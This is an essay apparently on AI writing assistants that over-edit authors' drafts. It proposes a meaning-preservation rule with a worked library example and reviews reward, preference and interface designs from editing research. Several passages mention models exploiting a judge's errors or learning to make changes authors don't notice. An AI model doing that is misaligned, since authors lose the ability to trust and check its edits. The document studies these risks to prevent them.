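The hardest cases are those where readers understand something other than what the author meant. In one of the stories, the writer used the line "The cold settled into me" to imply that the narrator died on a mountain, but a model wrote in its summary that the narrator decided to stay at the summit. The writer could point out the error, but some human readers might have made it too.

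Blind readers should therefore also read the original draft and describe what they think it means. If most of them understand the draft correctly but misunderstand the edit, the edit caused the problem. If they misunderstand both, even keeping every word would not have conveyed the author's meaning. A clearer version might serve the author better, though a novelist may want the ambiguity.

The same applies to strength. The committee member might intend "I still oppose the plan" as a firm objection, while her colleagues take it as a grumble before she votes for it anyway. Although she is the authority on what she meant, their reading is better evidence of how the sentence will be received at the meeting. An assistant that notices the risk should ask her whether she wants a firmer sentence, because she may know her colleagues well and have chosen the milder wording on purpose.

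## Writing a preservation rule and training a model to follow it

Editors' codes and AI developers' documents contain instructions to respect the author's meaning, but little guidance on what to cut first or when to stop and ask. The draft rule below is one proposed way to fill that gap, and it is specific enough to test.

1. In a light edit, correct errors and awkward wording, but don't change any claim, stance, hedge, scope limit, attribution or reason.
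2. If a correction would change one of these, leave the author's words in place and ask.
3. When shortening, cut repetition first, then filler, then extra illustrations, and stop once the text fits.
4. Keep the main claim at its original strength, any dissent, and the author's own reasons with their hedges and limits. If anything else has to go, remove it completely instead of leaving a stronger or weaker version.
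5. Tell the author about every cut except repetition and filler, in a note outside the text.
6. If the limit is too tight for everything in point 4, ask the author what to keep.
7. If the author's instructions conflict with these points, follow the instructions.

Repetition here includes anything the readers already know. Filler is a word or phrase that the editor can remove without giving the author anything new to defend. An illustration is extra if the reason it supports is complete without it. Testers can check points 1 and 4 by asking whether each original claim and its edited version entail each other. Authors can settle which reasons matter by marking them in their drafts before the edit.

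Suppose the committee member had typed "weekday mornings may matters more". Either "may matter" or "matters" would fix the grammar, but under point 1 the assistant should choose "may matter" because it keeps her hedge. If she had typed "I can prove this, because I have visitor counts for only six weeks", she almost certainly meant "can't". But that correction would reverse a claim, so the assistant should ask her before making it. She may find the question fussy, though she can answer it in one word.

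### The library paragraph at 60, 40 and 15 words

At 60 words, the order of cuts is enough. The committee knows its own plan, so the opening sentence is repetition, and "I think" is filler. Cutting those and the two illustrations, the full room on a Saturday and the four people by the radiator, leaves 58 words, all of them hers and in their original order:

> Our chair says weekends will bring in more people, and he is probably right. I still oppose the plan, because weekday mornings may matter more to people whose homes are cold. I can't prove this with only six weeks of visitor counts. But we should judge a library by its emptiest hour rather than its busiest.

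The classification of the sentence about Saturday is doubtful. That sentence explains why the busiest hour is a poor test, so she might call it a reason. In that case the assistant would keep it and cut the sentence about the chair, leaving 57 words.

At 40 words, there is no filler or illustration left to remove. Point 4 doesn't protect the chair's prediction, so that sentence can go. Cutting "rather than its busiest", a contrast that her test largely implies, brings the text to exactly 40 words:

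> I still oppose the plan, because weekday mornings may matter more to people whose homes are cold. I can't prove this, because I have visitor counts for only six weeks. But we should judge a library by its emptiest hour.

The note would read, "I left out your agreement with the chair about visitor numbers, the full room on Saturday and the people by the radiator." At the start of this reference, the 40-word version that kept her case included a concession to the chair, "even if it brings in more people". That wording breaks point 4 because it weakens her "probably right" to a possibility. She might still prefer that version, because colleagues who see no concession at all may think she ignored the chair, so the rule may not give the best answer here.

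At 15 words, it stops giving an answer. Her opposition fits with either of her reasons, but not with both:

> I oppose the plan: weekday mornings may matter more to people whose homes are cold.

> I still oppose the plan, because we should judge a library by its emptiest hour.

The rule doesn't rank her reasons. She links the cold homes directly to her opposition with "because", while the emptiest-hour test is the argument nobody else on the committee will make. Under point 6, the assistant can show her both sentences and let her choose. If the text goes straight into a form with nobody there to choose, the developer needs a tie-breaker. "Keep the reason that comes first" would be predictable, but it would drop her most unusual argument.

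### A fixed rule or case-by-case judgment

A good human editor considers why a writer hedged. A nervous student may hedge every sentence out of habit, and a second-language writer may write "it is possible that" because she doesn't know a firmer phrase. An editor who notices this can help, but a fixed rule to preserve hedges would keep these along with the ones that express real doubt.

But a model can guess wrong about what the author wants, and such errors are hard to test for, because deleting a hedge can always be defended as a guess that the author would prefer the text without it. Under a fixed rule to preserve hedges, the deletion is an error regardless of what the model guessed.

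Changing too little is also the cheaper mistake, because the author can ask for more changes but can't reverse one she hasn't noticed.

Experiments with prompts suggest that models can follow explicit limits without doing worse work. *When Models Edit Too Much* compared the request "Fix and complete my function" with one that added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The added instruction reduced unnecessary changes in all 50 combinations of model and settings tested. The average amount of change beyond the smallest possible fix fell from 0.195 to 0.131, on a scale where 1 would mean changing everything. The share of repairs that worked rose by 2.3 percentage points. In grammar correction, Karpo and Chernodub found that a list of permitted corrections helped the strongest models, though the benefit varied by model.

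A fixed rule therefore seems better as the default for content. The assistant still has to make many judgments, such as whether "make this better" is a request for a light edit and whether a sentence about Saturdays is a reason or an illustration.

### Why training can produce over-editing

Developers often train assistants by having people compare two responses and then making the preferred kind more likely. A rater can see at once that one edited version reads better, but has to compare it with the draft word by word to notice that the edit removed "may". If these ratings are the main source of feedback, the model learns more about making text read well than about preserving what the user wrote.

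Some experiments show this preference directly. In *RLDE* (Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues, 2026), three language specialists rated edits of 200 paragraphs without knowing which system had made them. A 2023 version of GPT-4 got the highest score for overall quality, 4.6 out of 5, although the raters considered 22% of its edits unnecessary or harmful. The researchers' own system scored 4.4, made 12% unnecessary edits and preserved meaning better. The raters had good reasons for their preference, since GPT-4's grammar and fluency were better. But a developer who trained only on their overall scores would reward the system that made more needless changes.

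In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, a model edited arguments once, then kept editing its own output until it had completed 11 rounds. Raters comparing the results ranked the 11-round version first 82% of the time, even though it had drifted well away from the original argument. The raters hadn't written the arguments, and the researchers had chosen them because they were rude, unclear or unserious, so heavy editing may have been an improvement. Writers can have a similar preference, though. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers liked AI versions less when those versions stayed closer to their stance.

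Developers sometimes deliberately reward change. In *RewriteLM*, Shu, Luo and colleagues (2023) describe training Google models to rewrite text on request. They warn that unintended edits make users less satisfied, but they were also concerned that a rewrite with only minor changes would seem ineffective. They therefore discarded training examples in which the text changed unexpectedly little, and their scoring function gave zero to any rewrite too close to the source.

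For requests to shorten a text, the function also gave a score of zero to anything longer than 60% of the original. In the researchers' own test set, the versions people wrote averaged about 80% of the original length, so a typical human answer would have scored zero.

Shu and colleagues' function also guarded against changes of meaning by requiring the source and the rewrite to entail each other. Five language experts rated the final model slightly above ChatGPT for preserving content (1.84 against 1.78 out of 2), although it changed about twice as much of the text. Training of this kind may preserve content but still teach a model to rewrite even sentences that were already good.

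Outsiders can't inspect the rewards behind current assistants, so it is an open question how far the same causes explain their over-editing.

### Learning from human revisions

The most direct way to teach a model restraint is to show it how people edit. Shu and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia revisions, with the editors' summaries, such as "make the text easier to read", as instructions. CoEdIT, another 2023 system, was trained on instructions written for specific editing tasks. Both systems learned by imitation, so they could only be as restrained as their examples, and Shu and colleagues had deliberately selected revisions with substantial changes.

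Imitation can also teach a model to reproduce particular corrections instead of a general habit. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, researchers trained a small model on the smallest possible repairs for certain kinds of bug. It then fixed 93% of new bugs of the same kinds but only 46% of bugs of other kinds, and its score on a general programming test fell from 32.6% to 17.7%. A writing model trained on corrected commas and articles might fail to correct a dangling clause.

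*Can AI writing be salvaged?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) describes LAMP, a larger resource for prose. The researchers turned published paragraphs, most of them from fiction in *The New Yorker*, into writing instructions. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B each answered a third of the instructions, producing 1,057 paragraphs of about 205 words each. Eighteen professional writers then made 8,035 edits and assigned almost all of them to seven categories, including cliché, redundant exposition, awkward phrasing and lack of specific detail.

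Unlike an ordinary preference comparison between two responses, these edits show exactly which phrases professionals object to. Expert readers also preferred the writers' edited versions to a model's, and both to the unedited text. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025) uses edits like these to build a reward for writing quality.

LAMP is a poor guide to preservation, however, because models wrote the drafts. The editors had no author to misrepresent and could add whatever improved the paragraph. In one example, about a father and daughter eating at a Japanese restaurant, an editor cut the sound of chopsticks and added that the two had been meeting there for two years, since the narrator's mother died. That makes a better story, but an assistant that made the same edit to a user's memoir would be making up facts about the user's life.

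Training on the professionals' edits could also teach a model to remove hedges. Chakrabarty and colleagues quote a writer who advised replacing "seemed to amplify" with "amplified" unless there was some specific doubt about the action. That exception is important, but the edits record only that a professional deleted "seemed to". In LAMP, nobody can say whether the phrase expressed real doubt, because no human wrote the draft.

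A better collection would contain people's own drafts, a copyeditor's changes, and the author's decision to accept or reject each change. It should also include many sentences that needed no change, since a model trained only on corrected sentences may learn that every sentence needs correcting.

### Combining quality, meaning and edit size

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several outputs, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring outputs more likely. The score is called the reward. A simple reward for editing would be:

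reward = quality + a × preservation − b × change

Quality is how much the edit improves the text, from 0 to 1. Preservation is the share of the author's essential units that survive at the same strength. Change is the share of words the model changed. The developer chooses the weights a and b. The table uses invented scores for three ways of editing the same draft, and the last three columns show the reward under different weights.

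| Edit | Quality | Preservation | Change | a = 0.2, b = 0.1 | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Light edit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| Full rewrite | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.80 | −6.90 |

With low weights, the rewrite scores highest even though it loses two fifths of the essential units. With both weights at 1, the light edit scores highest. If the penalty for change is too high, the model gets its best score by returning the draft unchanged, even when the draft contains errors.

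The reward needs both the preservation term and the change term. Deleting "may" from the library paragraph changes one word in 111, so with b = 1 it adds only 0.009 to the penalty for change. But if the author has four essential units and the deletion makes one of them stronger, preservation falls from 1 to 0.75, which lowers the reward by 0.25. Without the penalty for change, a full rewrite that kept every unit but none of her phrasing would score 1.9, while the light edit would score 1.5.

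When the task is to shorten a text, the change term should count only the words the model adds, because counting deletions would penalize the model for doing what was asked. The 40-word version above adds no words, unlike the smooth version.

Researchers have used these reward terms for several years. *Towards an On-device Agent for Text Rewriting* (2023) proposed a reward that combines entailment in both directions, output length and the amount of editing, with different weights for different tasks.

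Parkar and colleagues rewarded a small editing system for readability, fluency and grammar, and penalized it for losing meaning or length. Without the penalty for lost meaning, the system learned to raise its readability reward by deleting words, and it cut texts to 55% of their length, compared with 97% when the penalty was in place. They also warn that a system can settle into making no edits, and they encouraged random exploration early in training to prevent this. Because they measured meaning with embeddings, their penalty might not detect a lost hedge.

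*When Models Edit Too Much* gave a working code repair a score of 0.1 minus its excess change, and a failed repair −0.2. A working repair therefore scored lower than a failed one if its excess change was above 0.3. Training with this reward gave an average excess change of 0.050, compared with 0.189 when only correctness was rewarded, and 78% of repairs worked, compared with 74%. The trained model also made smaller changes to real bugs in another programming language, although it could fix few of them.

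This is good evidence that a model can learn restraint without becoming less capable, but only for code, where a program can test whether a repair works. No program can test prose this way, so a developer would have to rely on a model judge to score quality and preservation, and the trained model could learn to exploit the judge's errors.

The prose experiment on inappropriate arguments shows the trade-off more clearly. Its reward combined the appropriateness of the whole argument with the share of individual edits that passed checks for similarity, fluency and resemblance to human editing patterns. When the researchers rewarded appropriateness alone, 90% of the edited arguments passed an automatic test of appropriateness, but their similarity to the originals was only 0.33. With the full reward, similarity was 0.74, but only 42% passed.

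The 11-round version of those arguments also shows how changes accumulate over repeated edits. Each edit stayed close to the text it started from, but similarity to the original argument fell by 0.24 by the last round. The same could happen when a user types "improve this" several times, so an assistant should compare each version with the author's first draft as well as the previous version.

Another approach is to reward a model for leaving correct sentences alone. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this for Chinese in *Harnessing Rule-Based Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Grammatical Error Correction*. Their formula gave a model 4 points for preserving a correct sentence (6 in their text) and 2.1 for properly correcting a faulty one. The model lost 0.1 for changing a correct sentence and 0.05 for leaving an error in place.

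This training raised the precision of a model that reasons before answering from 58% to 61% on one test, and from 48% to 62% on another. But a simpler model that had only learned to imitate corrections was more precise on both, at 65% and 64%. The reward mostly restored precision that the reasoning step had reduced. About 96% of the sentences in the second test contained errors, so it is weak evidence of whether the model had learned to leave good sentences alone.

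*CSRP* (2026), also on Chinese, favours the corrections that bring the most improvement per edit. A reward based only on that ratio could lead the model to leave errors in place. If one edit improves a text by 0.3 and five edits improve it by 1.0, the single edit has the better ratio (0.3 per edit against 0.2).

### Preference pairs in which the smaller edit wins

A developer can also train a model on pairs of edits, making the better edit in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely. To teach restraint, the developer should pair edits that fix the same problems and label the one that changes less as better. If the label depended only on the size of the edit, leaving the draft unchanged would always count as best.

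The code experiment included this method. The model produced eight repairs for each bug, and the researchers kept the ones that worked and paired the smallest with the largest. After training on these pairs, the model's average excess change was 0.092, compared with 0.050 for the model trained with the combined reward. The two models produced about the same share of working repairs, but the model trained on pairs lost 4.6 points on the general programming test, while the other lost none.

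For prose, a developer could have a model correct the same draft eight times, discard every version that misses an error or changes an essential unit, and pair the smallest remaining edit with the largest. LAMP's pairs aren't suitable for this because the better text is always the one somebody edited, which could teach a model that edited text is better than unedited text.

### Learning from users' corrections

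Users often correct an assistant's text, and a company can collect these corrections for free. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train a model on each correction. The model can learn to imitate the corrected text, to prefer it to its own version, or to reduce the number of changes users make.

Each method has a weakness. For example, imitation works badly if users fix only the worst problems, because the model then learns to copy text that is still mediocre. Misra and colleagues trained separate versions of a model with different methods, then used a program to favour whichever version users had to correct least. In two writing tasks, this did better than relying on any single kind of feedback. However, the users were simulated, and they were correcting text that a model had written.

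With real authors, the main problem would be changes they don't notice. If the committee member restores a "may" that the assistant deleted, the assistant learns something valuable about her, but if she misses the deletion, the edit counts as perfect because no correction is recorded. Röttger and colleagues' participants seldom edited the AI text, so unnoticed changes could be common. A model that learned only to reduce corrections might get better at making changes that authors don't notice. Developers could limit this risk by having the assistant sometimes ask about a specific change, for example, "I removed 'may' here. Is that right?"

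### What design can do without retraining

A company that builds a writing tool on someone else's model may not be able to retrain it, but it can still control what the model is allowed to change and what the author sees. Prompts help somewhat, though the interface can offer firmer guarantees. In van Nuenen's measurements, asking the model to keep the author's voice reduced changes in style by about a third.

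If the author selects one sentence for editing, a program can copy the rest of the draft unchanged, so the model can't alter it. The author could also lock a sentence such as "I still oppose the plan" and let the model edit everything around it. Either method takes a few seconds, but she has to know in advance which sentences need help or protection. These restrictions also prevent corrections that affect several sentences, such as making the tense consistent.

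Marked changes let the user decide afterwards which edits to keep. They work best when she can accept or reject each one separately, which is difficult after a full rewrite. For example, if a model changes "people whose homes are cold" to "those with cold homes", a program that compares the two versions may show this as two changes. If she accepts only the first, she gets "those with cold homes are cold".

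The model for editing arguments avoids this by proposing self-contained changes to individual sentences. After training, 67% of its suggestions passed all three automatic checks, up from 54%. Human ratings of how closely the suggestions resembled a person's edits rose much less, from 4.42 to 4.46 out of 5. The researchers recommend that authors review every suggestion, partly because a tool like this could otherwise be used to police people's tone.

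Chakrabarty and colleagues also describe InkSync, an editor that suggests edits the writer can apply directly. It warns the writer about possible factual errors, helps her verify them, and lets her audit the text later. Compared with a standard chat interface, it reduced factual errors and made editing more efficient. That result concerns new facts added to a text, whereas removing a hedge adds no new fact to check.

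Smaller edits are easier to review. In the code study, three experienced programmers compared pairs of working repairs, and they found the repair with less excess change easier to review in about 95% of the cases where they reached a verdict. An edited paragraph takes little time to review either way, but a 10,000-word report might come back with 300 marked changes. At five seconds each, the author would need 25 minutes to review them, and many people would probably click "accept all" instead.

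A tool could reduce the burden by grouping the changes, so that the author approves all the spelling corrections at once and looks at changes to claims one by one. The model shouldn't do this sorting alone, because it might classify the deletion of "may" as a wording change. A simple program can also flag every change to a number or to words such as "may", "only", "not" and "because". It would raise some false alarms and miss hedges that aren't on its list, but it would catch a change to a listed word even when the new sentence reads well.

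For a shortened text, a list of omissions is more useful than marked changes, since most of the marks would be deletions. The 22-word note for the 40-word library version takes about six seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Reading the draft and the new version side by side would take almost 40 seconds, and she might still miss something. The difference matters more for a 20-page report, where few authors would make the full comparison.

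However, an assistant won't list a limit that it dropped without noticing. A second model or a program could catch the omission by checking the final text against a list of the draft's claims, hedges and reasons made before the edit. This adds some computing time but very little reading, because the author needs to see only the missing or changed items.
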